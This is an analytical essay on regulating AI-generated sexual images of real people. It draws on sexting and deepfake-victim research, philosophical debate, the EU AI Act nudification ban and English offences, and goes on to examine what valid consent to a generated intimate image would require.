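A penalty can deter only people who know about it. Albury and Crawford draw on interviews with more than 330 Australians aged 18 to 30, very few of whom knew that sexting could carry a legal penalty. When told that minors could face child pornography charges for photographing themselves, one replied, "Isn't it a matter of consent?" Years later, a member of the Queensland Sentencing Advisory Council said that young people still did not realise sexting was an offence. Recorded offences in England and Wales more than doubled in three years, although the spread of smartphones and closer police attention could account for that. This evidence gives little reason to expect much deterrence, but it cannot rule out some, because none of it compares similar places with and without the rule.

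Under a "don't sext" policy, a pupil whose picture someone has forwarded has to begin her complaint by admitting that she broke the rule. Hasinoff made this point in Denverite's *How should schools handle sexting?* (2016), asking why such a pupil would go to a counsellor or principal. In the British study that ASCL published, young people almost never reported to platforms, parents or schools. Its lead author, Jessica Ringrose, says in the University of Kent's *Young peoples’ rates of reporting online sexual harassment and abuse ‘shockingly low’* that young people feared victim-blaming and thought reporting would make things worse. Embarrassment and doubt that anyone can help also keep victims quiet, so the law is at most one reason they don't report.

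### The reply from the bright line

A rule that ignores consent has advantages when the person shown is a child. The prosecutor has to prove only what the image shows and how old the person is. No lawyer cross-examines a 14-year-old about whether she agreed, and an adult who groomed her cannot argue that she did. Adults were involved in more than a third of the American cases, and a consent defence would have let all of them make that argument. The argument would be wrong anyway, because a minor cannot give valid consent to a sexual image.

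This is a good answer to anyone who wants to make such images lawful. Albury and Crawford partly take that position, since they want the law to recognise the sexual agency of older teenagers. But people can object to punishing victims without sharing that view. The image can stay illegal, police can seize it and platforms can remove it, while the law exempts the child in it from prosecution.

The bright-line rule was also harder to apply than it looks. The arrest rates show that police took abuse into account even though the statutes gave no guidance on it. Salter and colleagues describe the same reliance on discretion in Australia, where the law in most places did little to prevent children from being prosecuted for sexting, whether or not it was consensual. Officers and prosecutors still had to decide who had wronged whom, but they did so privately, case by case, rather than leaving it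 to a court to decide in public.

### Two kinds of reform

Many American states responded by creating misdemeanour offences, which spared teenagers a felony record but, as Hasinoff notes, still covered all teenage sexting regardless of consent. She told Denverite about a case in which prosecutors charged nobody because felony charges against so many pupils seemed absurd. She guessed that if a misdemeanour had been available, they would have charged victims, perpetrators and bystanders alike. That is speculation, but the Queensland cautions also suggest that mild sanctions are easier to apply to everyone involved.

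England and Wales kept the offence but made abuse an explicit test for enforcing it. In January 2016 the Home Office introduced "Outcome 21", which lets police record a crime without taking formal action if such action would not be in the public interest. The National Police Chiefs' Council (2017) said this outcome might suit cases in which the images were made and shared without abuse and officers found no exploitation, grooming, profit motive or malicious intent.

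Charges have fallen since police began recording Outcome 21, according to figures that the University of Suffolk obtained under freedom of information law. The timing is consistent with the reform having caused the fall but does not prove it. Police also still hold a record of the incident. *GD8*, the Disclosure and Barring Service's guidance on criminal record checks, says the aim is to avoid criminalising children who share consensually, but it does not guarantee that a chief officer will never disclose the incident. A girl who reports a leak may still worry that her own part in it will surface when she applies for a job.

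### How consent entered the law for adults

Adults had the reverse problem. They could generally send a willing partner a picture of themselves legally, but often no offence clearly fitted a partner who passed it on. Salter and colleagues found that adult victims in Australia had rarely obtained redress. In one exception, a New South Wales court sentenced a 20-year-old man to six months in jail for putting naked pictures of his ex-girlfriend on Facebook. The charge was publishing an indecent article, and the court could find only one earlier decision on similar facts, from New Zealand. An indecency charge depends on whether the picture is offensive, so even this man was not convicted of publishing the pictures without her consent.

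"Revenge porn" laws did mention consent. The North Yorkshire Police, Fire and Crime Commissioner's *Suffering in Silence* (2018) sets out the two main elements of the offence that Parliament created for England and Wales in 2015: sharing a private sexual photo or video without the depicted person's consent, and doing so to cause embarrassment or distress. Whether sharing was a crime therefore depended on that person's consent. The requirement that the sharer intend embarrassment or distress soon became controversial.

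Requiring proof of intent to cause distress reserves criminal punishment for people who act maliciously. It spares someone who carelessly shows a picture to a friend, or who wrongly assumes that the person in it would not mind. But many perpetrators have other motives. A man who posts his ex-girlfriend's picture to impress other men, or to sell it, may hope that she never finds out. He exposes her as much as a malicious man would, yet a prosecutor who must prove that he wanted to distress her will probably lose.

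Another way to protect people who make an honest mistake is to acquit anyone who reasonably believed that the person consented. Parliament adopted this test, which the Law Commission had proposed, in the Online Safety Act 2023. A conviction no longer requires an intention to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, but such an intention makes the offence more serious. This change matters particularly for synthetic images, because someone who makes them for his own use or for a forum of strangers often does not want the woman depicted to see them.

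### What carries over to adults and generators

If a man uses an adult acquaintance's holiday photos to generate a sexual picture of her, she took no part in making it, so a ban would not make her an offender and nobody can tell her that she should not have posed for it. The teenagers' experience is more relevant to adults who make such images of themselves or agree to them. If a woman generates an intimate image of herself and sends it to her partner, who then posts it, a law against making the image would mean that she could not report him without confessing to a crime. A ban that applies only to the services, as Minnesota's does, avoids this problem, and a wider ban could avoid it by exempting the person depicted.

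Removing the threat of prosecution would not by itself bring victims forward. Victims of the 2015 offence had usually done nothing illegal, yet the North Yorkshire commissioner, after contact with almost 100 of them, found that they were afraid to go to the police in case their names became public. The offence did not give them automatic anonymity, though its 2023 replacement does. Reporting matters more under a consent-centred rule than under a ban, because the prosecution has to prove that the person depicted did not consent. That person is usually the best witness, and there may be no case without their evidence. Under a ban, the prosecution has to prove only what the image shows and who made or shared it.

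The bright line does have that advantage, but it was tolerable for teenagers partly because police often declined to enforce it. An automatic filter on an image generator applies its rule to every request, with no officer to decide that a case is harmless, so any exception has to be written into the rule from the start.

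## Does the sexting finding carry over to generated images?

Sexting is associated with distress mainly when someone is coerced into sending an image, receives one they didn't want, or has one leaked, and much less when everyone involved wanted the exchange. People can likewise generate sexual images of a real adult with or without that person's consent. By this argument, consent should decide which generated images to allow.

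The first premise has fairly good support and the second is obviously true, but the conclusion also assumes that a lack of consent does similar damage when software made the picture, and that consent prevents the damage. It leaves out people who aren't in the picture but might be hurt by it.

### The person depicted may do nothing

A woman who sexts has to take a picture and send it. Researchers can ask her why she did it and use her answer to distinguish willing from pressured sexting. An acquaintance can generate a sexual image from her holiday photos without her doing anything. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, describes this as abuse that no longer depends on direct contact, coercion or even the victim's awareness.

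A sext is some evidence that the sender agreed to take the picture, even if pressure made that agreement invalid, whereas a generated image is no evidence of what the person in it wanted. A consent-centred rule for generators therefore has to treat silence as refusal, because most people depicted will never have had a chance to agree or refuse.

Much of the sexting evidence does not apply when a woman doesn't know that an image of her has been generated. The clearest results compare willing senders with pressured ones, and she is in neither group. The comparison would apply if a partner pressured her into agreeing to an image. The closest match is non-consensual sharing, in which someone passes on a picture without the sender's knowledge. But the survey with the most direct questions about such sharing was given to people who had done it, not to the people in the pictures.

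Even that match is imperfect, since a forwarded sext shows the sender's real body and a generated image does not. The person depicted can truthfully say the image is fake, which could make things easier for her, but she may have to convince other people of that, which could make things worse.

### How many people know of such an image

*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in May and June 2023 and found that 2.2% knew of someone making, sharing or threatening to share a deepfake pornographic video of them. Other studies give very different figures. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) used the same survey but counted any digitally altered nude or sexual image. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier survey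 of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The highest figure comes from *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026), a study of American teenagers, for whom no consent could make such an image lawful.

| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues | 16,693 adults in ten countries | Deepfake video made, shared or threatened | 2.2% |
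| Umbach, Henry and Beard | The same adults | Any altered sexual image made | 8.0% |
| Survey cited by Flynn and colleagues | 6,109 people in three countries | Altered image made, shared or threatened | Over 14% |
| Steel | 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 | AI sexual image made | 36.3% |

Definitions explain some of this spread, since the first two rows come from the same people, but not all of it. A survey by Thorn, a child-safety organisation, found that only 6% of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 had experienced sexual deepfake abuse. The 2023 figures are also dated, because the technology has since become much easier to use.

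Men in the ten-country survey were about twice as likely as women to report that someone had made a deepfake video of them (1.6% against 0.7%). Yet in a 2019 count cited in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), everything on the five most popular deepfake pornography sites targeted women. Those sites mostly showed entertainers, whom a general survey hardly reaches. All these surveys also miss people who never found out that someone had made an image of them, which may help explain the difference. Extortionists, who have increasingly targeted men, have to tell their victims about the image, whereas a man who swaps pictures of women with his friends has good reason to hide this from the women.

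### Disapproval is not harm

Much of the survey evidence on synthetic images is about public opinion. Umbach and colleagues asked respondents whether certain acts should be crimes, on a scale from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely). Sharing a deepfake of an ordinary person scored 0.27 points lower than sharing a real image without consent, and making a deepfake scored 0.56 points lower than filming or photographing someone without consent. Respondents were most lenient about viewing deepfakes, and whether the person shown was famous made almost no difference.

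*Violation of my body* (Brigham et al., 2024) asked 315 Americans to imagine deepfakes of themselves. The 18 scenarios varied what the fake showed, who had made it and why. Respondents strongly opposed anyone making such fakes without their consent, and opposed sharing them even more strongly, particularly if the content was sexual. Some were more tolerant of people who only sought the content out. Opinions also varied with the respondent's gender, their relationship to the imagined creator and their attitudes to sexual consent.

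None of this measures harm to the people depicted. Only 28.1% of respondents in the ten-country survey knew even a little about deepfake pornography, so most were judging something the questionnaire had just described to them. Opinions about who suffers also follow stereotypes. In a study by Eaton and colleagues in Australia, the United States and Britain, participants thought sexual deepfakes harmed male victims less than female victims, and Black women less than Asian or white women.

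But the surveys are good evidence about what to assume when someone hasn't said whether they consent. Umbach and colleagues asked respondents how far they agreed that people shouldn't get upset if someone makes a fake sexual video of them without permission. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7, the average was between 1.4 and 1.8 in every country. A rule that treats silence as refusal would therefore match the wishes of nearly everyone it covers.

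Umbach, Henry and Beard came closer to measuring harm. They asked the 3,189 people who had experienced any image-based sexual abuse about their most significant experience, and 61.4% reported at least one harm. A third said it had damaged their mental health, and women were 1.69 times as likely as men to say so. Men more often found the experience funny or flattering, or said they were fine with it. However, these results combine altered images with secret photographs, stolen pictures, threats and leaks, so they don't show how harmful the altered images were. The researchers also did not compare victims' mood with anyone else's, so their survey has no equivalent of the sexting studies' estimates for depression.

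### What victims describe

Interviews give a fuller picture of the harm, though from far fewer people. Flynn and colleagues interviewed 15 Australian victims of sexual deepfake abuse and 10 perpetrators in June 2024. Most of the victims learned about the images from the perpetrator or from friends and relatives. One, whom the researchers call Poppy, got an email from a stranger linking to a website where someone had posted a fake of her.

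*There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026), the second article from these interviews, describes anxiety, depression, shame, heavy drinking and withdrawal from social life. Taylor found that someone had set up a subscription page in her name with her face on another woman's naked body. One of her managers followed the page and told her he had assumed it was a side job. Ashanti worried about how she would explain such an image if an employer's background check found it.

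Most of this resembles what victims of real leaked images report. For *It's Torture for the Soul* (2021), McGlynn and colleagues interviewed 75 people, mostly about real images. The study found harms beyond immediate distress, including isolation, a rupture in victims' social lives and a sense of existential threat, according to the summary in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026). The resemblance supports the argument from sexting because it suggests that exposure can hurt people even if the body shown is not their own.

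Several of the Australian victims also dreaded having to prove that a picture was fake. Stella's former partner sent her fakes, insisted that they showed her, and said that nobody else would be able to tell. She did not want to explain to a male police officer why the body was not hers. In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, the philosophers Rini and Cohen (2022) call this "illocutionary wronging", because a fake can force someone to make statements she would rather not make, such as a public denial. A denial may not work, because in experiments that Flynn and colleagues cite, people kept relying on deepfakes after learning that they were fabricated.

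Other people's reactions can do more damage than the picture itself. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) describes Riya, a 23-year-old student whose peers circulated explicit images with her face on them. She faced pressure to resign from every student organisation she belonged to, and her mother told her to give up her studies. She did not report it because she expected publicity and retaliation and doubted that the police could identify anyone.

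Consenting to a sexual image does not protect the person in it from people who condemn her for it. Riya had not consented, but the people who punished her were reacting to a sexual image of a young woman, and they probably would not have been kinder if she had made it willingly and someone had leaked it.

These interviews cannot show how common such harm is or how bad it is on average. The Australian participants came from a recruitment company's database and volunteered to talk, so both people who shrugged off the experience and those who suffered most may be underrepresented. But the interviews do describe a sequence of events. When a manager mistakes a fake account for a side job, or an organisation pushes a student out after seeing a fake, it is hard to argue that the distress came first and the image had nothing to do with it.

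### The image he keeps to himself

All of that concerns images the victim knew about, and usually images other people had seen. The harder case is an acquaintance who generates a sexual picture of a woman from her holiday photos and shows it to no one. The Law Commission thought that a synthetic image does little or no harm to a person who does not know about it. Sexting research cannot show whether that is right, because people can only report distress about images they know exist.

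The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in defence of the state's nudification ban, recounts what three women told legislators in February 2026. A man they knew and trusted had made sexual images of them and dozens of other women. One of the three, Jessica Guistolise, had been close friends with him for over 20 years, and he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account.

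Guistolise was afraid to leave her house for weeks. When she goes out to dinner, she still looks around and wonders who knows. Molly Kelly, who was six months pregnant when she found out, stopped going to work because she was afraid of where the pictures might be. Megan Hurley missed two months of work and went into debt while she tried to recover and helped notify the other women. She had never taken or exchanged nude pictures, so no warning against sexting could have helped her.

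The Attorney General had an interest in choosing powerful testimony, and it is unclear how far the man had spread the images. Hurley said that pictures of her would be online forever, while Guistolise and Kelly described not knowing where theirs were. But the uncertainty was part of the harm. Kim, one of the Australian victims, told Flynn and colleagues that "the unknown stuff kills you as much as the image that goes out". A woman who finds an image on a friend's computer has only his word that he never sent it to anyone, and she now has reason to doubt it.

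Not everyone reacts this way. Umbach, Henry and Beard let respondents describe other harms, and in about three-quarters of the 274 answers they analysed, people reported no impact. Some explained that nobody else had seen the images. A Dutch woman said of a man who still had footage of her that she did not think it was a problem, since it had never come out. But a Polish woman in the same survey was terrified that a wider group of people would see material of her. Footage of a real event is not a synthetic image, but these answers show that some people who know about a privately held image are untroubled by it. Whether they trust the person who has it probably matters a great deal.

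The evidence is also unclear on how often people who make such images keep them private. All ten perpetrators whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed had both made and shared images. In the much larger ten-country survey, 1.0% of respondents admitted making deepfake pornography and 0.7% admitted sharing it. Even if everyone who shared it had also made some, about three in ten makers had not shared theirs. Both percentages are small and self-reported, so the true fraction could be quite different.

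People who make these images also judge the risk poorly. One perpetrator, John, told Flynn and colleagues that he and his friends had not cared about the woman's perspective because they assumed the picture would never reach her. Another, Malik, said he had not thought about it until he got home. Several said the software was so easy to use that they had drifted into making the images out of curiosity.

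The risk of a leak, which Allen stressed, is therefore a good reason to forbid private images, especially as the maker gives up little by stopping. But this reason weakens as the risk shrinks. If a man made an image of a woman on a computer with no internet connection, looked at it once and destroyed it, there would be hardly any risk of a leak, but many people would still think he had wronged her.

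### Fantasies and drawings

The philosopher Carl Öhman named this puzzle in *Introducing the Pervert's Dilemma* (2020). Most people think it is wrong to make a sexual deepfake of someone without consent, even for private use, but acceptable to have sexual fantasies about someone without asking. Yet if nobody else ever sees the deepfake, it is hard to say what makes it worse than the fantasy. A few of Brigham and colleagues' respondents also compared private images to fantasies or drawings, and Flynn and colleagues note that people who found such fakes acceptable most often said the fakes did no harm.

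Öhman accepts that a single deepfake, considered on its own, is much like a fantasy. According to Umbach and colleagues' summary, he answers that the wrong becomes clear in the context of gender inequality and violence against women. This explains why a man with pictures of 80 female acquaintances seems to be doing more than fantasising. It explains less convincingly how he wronged any one of them. The argument would also make it hard to condemn a private deepfake that a woman made of a man, although he might object just as strongly.

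Öhman's answer also gives consent a smaller role than a consent-centred rule needs. If such images are wrong because they contribute to inequality, a woman's agreement to one does not obviously remove the wrong. A defender could reply that the inequality consists largely in men disregarding what women want, so images that women have agreed to would not contribute to it. That reply is plausible, but it bases the objection on the woman's wishes, and the defender must again explain why those wishes extend to a file she will never see.

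De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, starts from those wishes. She argues that people's image and voice are so closely tied to their identity that they have a right against realistic digital manipulations that portray them in ways they would not want. This right does not depend on an audience, so it also covers images kept private. It fits a consent-centred rule well, though the two could give different results for someone who would not have minded but was never asked. It is harder to explain why realism matters so much. A skilled artist could draw the same woman in the same pose against her will, and few people think she has a right to stop him drawing in private.

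Story and Jenkins (2023), in *Deepfake Pornography and the Ethics of Non-Veridical Representations*, object to deepfake pornography because of its effect on a person's social identity. People have an interest in controlling how they relate to others, and distributing a false representation of someone interferes with that interest. Deepfakes are especially worrying because viewers find them hard to doubt. This closely matches the testimony, since Taylor's manager came to see her differently. But this objection applies to distribution, and Story and Jenkins conclude that making and viewing a deepfake in private is worrying but may not be inherently wrong.

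The comparison with fantasy fails because a generated image can leak and a fantasy cannot. Drawings and diaries can leak too, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro point out that people made humiliating sexual caricatures and darkroom composites of real people long before computers. A realistic generated image is different because strangers who saw it would think they had learned something about the woman in it, whereas readers of a leaked erotic diary learn about the writer's mind.

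A private generated image is therefore worse than a fantasy or a typical drawing mainly because of the harm it could cause if it left the maker's possession. That risk is enough to justify a rule against making such an image without consent, since a legislature cannot base the law on the man who reliably destroys the file. It remains open whether that man has still wronged the woman depicted. De Ruiter's account implies that he has, Story and Jenkins doubt it, and no survey could settle the question.

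### People who agreed

The argument from sexting also depends on the claim that an image does no harm if the person in it agreed to it. The studies of victims cannot test this, because their participants had not agreed. Umbach, Henry and Beard asked only about altered images that someone had made without the respondent's permission. The claim is untested in the surveys and interviews described here, because none of them compared people who had agreed to a synthetic intimate image with people who had not, or with people who had never had one made.

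There are signs that such people exist. Fontana and colleagues examined 1,526 public conversations in which the chatbot Grok had produced a sexualised image of a real person. In 57 of them (just under 4%), users wrote as if they were the person in the photo. Some probably were, but anyone can claim to be the person in a photo, and nobody asked these users how they felt about the result. Umbach and colleagues also mention a study in China in which people familiar with deepfakes found them more acceptable if the people shown had known and consented. These are opinions about acceptability, with the same limits as the other opinions.

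Sexting research offers some indirect evidence about generated images. If willingly sending a partner a real picture has little or no link with distress, a synthetic picture that a woman makes of herself for that partner should not be much worse. It may even be safer, because it does not show her actual body and she can deny that it is real if it leaks.

But generated images differ from sexts in ways that sexting studies could not have picked up. Someone who sends a photo knows what it shows, while someone who lets a partner generate images of her may be agreeing to any number of pictures, including some that show things she would refuse to do. She may also compare her own body with the one the software generated. These are guesses, but the null results on willing sexting are not evidence for or against them.

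A simple study would help. Researchers could ask a large sample of adults whether anyone, including themselves, had made a synthetic intimate image of them, whether they had agreed to it and wanted it, and who had seen it. If the researchers also measured everyone's depression and anxiety, then did so again a year later, they could make the same comparison as the better sexting studies without those studies' main weakness.

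### Harm to people who are not in the picture

A woman who agrees to a face swap using her face cannot consent for the performer whose body appears in it. Rini and Cohen raise a related worry about images that combine parts of different women into a pliable figure who cannot consent to anything. But when a generator has blended thousands of bodies, there may be no particular person whose consent was missing.

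Relatives can suffer too. Kim's mother started getting messages about the fakes of her daughter. But that harm followed from the abuse of Kim, so a rule that protected Kim would also have protected her mother.

Fear among women in general is harder to deal with. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a nationally representative survey of 1,403 British adults in which women were significantly more likely than men to fear becoming a target of deepfake pornography. This suggests that the technology may affect women whom nobody has targeted. A Danish woman told Umbach and colleagues that it was hard not to wonder whether she was already a victim without knowing it. The British survey did not show that fear had changed anyone's health or behaviour. But some of the Australian victims had stopped posting photos or left social media, and women who only fear such abuse might reasonably do the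 same.

These women fear that someone will make an image of them without asking. A woman who generates a picture of herself and shows it to her partner does not add to that fear, but the software she used may, because a stranger could use it on her neighbour's photos. Her consent does not resolve that concern, which depends on whether the provider can tell her request from the stranger's.

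## What counts as consent to a generated sexual image?

In case B, a woman's partner generates an intimate image of her with her recorded agreement. A consent-centred rule allows the image only if that agreement counts as consent, and a recording of her saying yes is not enough to establish that. He may have made twenty pictures when she agreed to one, or she may have said yes because he had been sulking for a week.

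The new European ban requires consent to be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". English law sets a looser standard for consent, but it clearly applies to private users, whom the European ban appears to leave out.

### What the European ban covers

The ban is part of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It covers realistic video and audio as well as pictures, so a cloned voice in a sexual recording can fall under it. The intimate parts are the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. Realism depends on the person, not the setting, so a believable nude of a woman on the moon counts as realistic even if the body looks nothing like her own.

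The ban covers altering an existing intimate picture only if the change exposes more of an intimate part or alters the sexual activity. It does not cover changing the background or adding a text heading. Someone could therefore take a nude that a woman once sent him, change the background from a bedroom to her office, and put her full name across the top without breaking the ban. Either edit could make a leak much worse for her, and only laws on sharing would help.

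The legislators argued that the ban is a proportionate limit on free expression partly because it does not cover images the person consented to. A total ban in Europe would therefore need a separate justification.

### How a provider breaks the ban

A provider breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to make such images. The AI Act defines that purpose by the provider's material, including its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A provider that advertises a website for undressing anyone in a photo would therefore struggle to deny that purpose.

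General-purpose image generators come under a separate test. A generator meets it if its design, training or features make non-consensual intimate images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and its provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A generator that produced a nude for most people who uploaded a photo and asked would meet the test, but a single accidental nude that nobody could reproduce would not be enough.

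The regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, suggest safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and giving people a way to report abuse. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or others report. What a provider can reasonably do depends partly on how it released the system, since it cannot repair a copy of an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded.

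The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the images, but under the recitals, measures that sufficiently reduce their likelihood are also enough. No filter blocks everything, so a strict reading of the article could put every capable image generator in breach. The recitals' standard is more workable, and they also specify that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability.

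Recital 12 is also puzzling for a service that wants to serve the women in cases A and B. Under the recital, if a provider intends its system to generate "material falling under this prohibition", the safeguards should enable "the reliable collection and demonstration of consent" by the depicted person. This makes sense if it refers to services for intimate images in general, which must then be able to show consent to stay lawful. It makes little sense if read literally, because the ban covers any system intended for non-consensual images, whatever its safeguards.

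On that reading, a provider cannot escape the ban by advertising its service for consensual pictures only. A tick box confirming that the other person agreed would hardly be reliable, since the acquaintance in case C would tick it too. This duty appears only in a recital, which guides courts in reading the law but does not create obligations by itself. Even so, a provider with no means of collecting consent would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate.

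National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office enforce the ban. According to the Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, they can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, and individuals can complain to them or go to court. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. The guidelines may clear up some of these doubts, but not conclusively, because the Commission describes its existing guidelines on prohibited AI practices as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

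### The private user

The AI Act bans only "deployers" from using a system to make non-consensual intimate images. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 5* defines a deployer as anyone using an AI system under their own authority, except in "a personal non-professional activity". A photo studio that generates nudes of its customers is a deployer. The acquaintance in case C is making pictures at home for himself, so he appears to fall outside the ban, even though images like his prompted it.

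The ban does not cover his posting the image in case D either, because the ban concerns only generation. Both acts would fall under national criminal law, which the regulation leaves in place. The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise making such an image and then making it public, if this is likely to cause the person serious harm. They have until June 2027 to comply. In a country that does no more than the directive requires, the man in case C might not be committing a crime, even though the company whose software he used could face a fine in the millions.

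One argument for this arrangement is that a single provider may serve millions of users, and a regulator can inspect its safeguards without searching anyone's laptop. But it leaves the woman in case C able to accuse only the company, and perhaps not even the company if it had good safeguards that failed once.

### Five words, four cases

The first four of the five words come from the definition of consent in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The GDPR also requires explicit consent for sensitive data, such as details of someone's sex life. Regulators have spent years interpreting these words for data, and their interpretations will probably guide how the words are applied to images.

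Consent is **freely given** if the person could have refused without suffering for it. The woman in case A usually passes this test, unless someone told her to make the picture. In cases C and D she gave no consent. Case B is hard to judge because the recording shows her answer but not what led up to it. If her partner threatened to publish an old photo unless she agreed, her consent is invalid on any view. If refusing would only have disappointed him, it is probably valid. A threat to leave her falls in between. He is free to end the relationship, but when someone agrees to sext for fear of losing a partner, researchers call it pressure.

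Consent is **specific** only if it is for "that generation or manipulation". The woman in case C may have posted her holiday photos for all her friends to see, but she agreed only to their seeing her on a beach. In case B, the woman's agreement to a topless picture does not cover a picture of her having sex. It is less clear whether every image needs separate consent, because generators often return several versions for one request. It would be sensible to accept consent to a described set, such as up to five topless pictures from one photo, but not to "whatever you like", because then neither person knows what she has accepted.

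**Informed** consent is harder to obtain for a generated image than for an ordinary photograph, because nobody knows what a generator will produce until it does. The woman in case B can know beforehand which photos her partner will use, what he will ask the generator for and who will see the result. But she can judge the picture only after it is made, so she should have a second chance to refuse then. Even the woman in case A has not given fully informed consent if she does not know that the service keeps her uploads or that its staff may look at them.

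**Unambiguous** consent needs a clear act, so silence and boxes ticked in advance do not count. If a woman's partner texts "Shall I make one of you?" and she replies with a laughing emoji, she has not consented. A real nude she sent him last year does not count as consent to a generated one either. The woman in case C did not consent by staying silent, because she did not know there was anything to object to.

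**Explicit** consent also requires her to state her agreement. Oddly, the woman in case A doesn't meet this standard. She has made her wishes plain by uploading her own photo and asking for a nude, but she has never stated that she consents. A cautious provider would ask her to confirm that she does, which would take her a few seconds and meet the requirement.

### How English law divides the problem

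Since February 2026, it has been an offence in England and Wales to create or request a "purported intimate image" of another person without their consent, according to SWGfL, a British online safety charity. Holder, a partner at a firm of solicitors, explains that the image must appear to be or include a photograph or film of the person, and must appear to show an adult in an intimate state. The law therefore excludes drawings, much as the European one does.

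The offence applies to private users, so the acquaintance in case C commits it even if he never shows the picture to anyone. The woman in case A does not commit it, because it concerns images of another person. *Deepfakes and the criminal law*, a Solicitors Journal article published before Parliament passed the offences, explained that someone could make a request without words, for example by meeting the conditions of another person's offer. It gave the proposed maximum sentence as six months in prison.

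The prosecutor has to prove that the depicted person did not consent and that the defendant did not reasonably believe she did. In English law, a person consents if she agrees by choice and has the freedom and capacity to make that choice. Pressure can therefore mean that the woman in case B did not consent, even though she said yes. But her partner would still be innocent if he reasonably believed she had chosen freely, for instance because the pressure came from someone else. He could hardly claim this if he had pressured her himself.

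The European article contains no defence of reasonable belief in consent. A studio that relied on a forged consent form might argue that it did not use the system "for the purpose" of making non-consensual images, because it thought the woman had agreed. A regulator could reply that the studio's purpose was to make this image of this woman, who had not agreed. Both readings are consistent with the text, but the first is fairer to a studio that made a serious effort to check.

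Sharing is a separate offence, and it is the one in case D. The College of Policing's *Sharing photographs or film of people in an intimate state* explains that since 31 January 2024 the offence has covered images that only appear to show someone, including deepfakes. For sharing, English law accepts either consent to the particular act or general consent that covers it. "Post any picture of me you like" could therefore protect the man who posts one, but the European test for generation would probably reject such a broad permission because it isn't specific.

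### Who has to prove what

Section 66I of Britain's Sexual Offences Act, added by the Crime and Policing Act 2026 and in force since 29 June 2026, makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". A "thing" can be a program, a file or an online service. The court asks whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant had done this. Under that test, supplying an add-on model sold for undressing people would be a crime, but supplying a general-purpose image generator might not be.

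The prosecutor doesn't have to show that anyone was depicted or that the maker expected users to act without consent. Consent matters only to a defence, under which the maker avoids conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to create images without consent. The maximum sentence is three years. Directors who consented to the offence or connived in it are liable along with their company. A hosting company that did not know it was storing such a tool commits no offence if it promptly removes the tool or disables access on finding out.

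| Rule | What the authority or prosecutor must show | What the accused must show |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban, provider | The system is meant for non-consensual intimate images, or foreseeably and reproducibly makes them without adequate safeguards | The article sets no burden, but a provider will need evidence of its safeguards |
| EU ban, professional user | The user's purpose was to make such images | The article sets no burden |
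| English creation and request offences | The depicted adult did not consent, and the defendant did not reasonably believe she did | Nothing about consent |
| English generator offence | A reasonable person would think the defendant made or supplied the thing to generate intimate images | That the defendant took all reasonable steps against non-consensual use |

The difference matters when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose a company builds a service for women who want pictures of themselves, a man uses it to make a picture of his neighbour, and experts disagree about whether the company's checks were good enough. The company should win under the European rule, because the authority would normally have to prove the breach, but it should lose in England, where it has to prove its defence.

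Putting this burden on the company makes some sense because the company, unlike the neighbour, knows what it built and tested. But "all reasonable steps" is a demanding standard for an offence that can lead to prison. A developer who took nine good precautions but overlooked an easy tenth could be guilty. Cautious companies will probably not offer such a service, which would leave the woman in case A no better off than under a ban.

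### What a yes should cover

The European test is whether the woman in case B agreed to the image being generated. It leaves open much of what she would care about, mostly what happens to the image afterwards.

Consent should first cover the content of the image. The person depicted should be able to agree to nudity but refuse sexual activity, or agree to be shown alone but refuse to be shown with another person. Under the consent-centred rule, the law can still prohibit some content they accept. The English offence of possessing strangulation pornography shows that a legislature can limit content on other grounds and still make consent the test for everything else.

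She also needs to decide who may see the picture. Sexting research gives the best reason to treat this as a separate decision, because much of the clearest harm begins when an image a woman sent to one person reaches others. "Share" is a poor word to use when asking her, because her partner may think it means only posting online, while she would object just as much to him showing people the picture on his phone in a pub.

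A time limit covers both how long her partner may make new pictures and how long he may keep those he has made. Open-ended consent given in the first month of a relationship would still be on file after a bitter separation. Permission that expires unless she renews it protects her without requiring her to remember it or confront him.

Reuse may matter most with generated images, because the pictures can be used to make more explicit ones and the source photos can train an add-on model. Agreeing to an add-on means agreeing to every picture that anyone with the file may ever request, so it should need its own explicit yes, even from someone who has already agreed to five pictures. A person who has not been asked about an add-on should count as having refused.

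### Changing her mind

Under the GDPR, a person can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful. The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities, so the woman in case B could invoke her right to withdraw against the company that runs the service but probably not against a partner who keeps the files on his own laptop.

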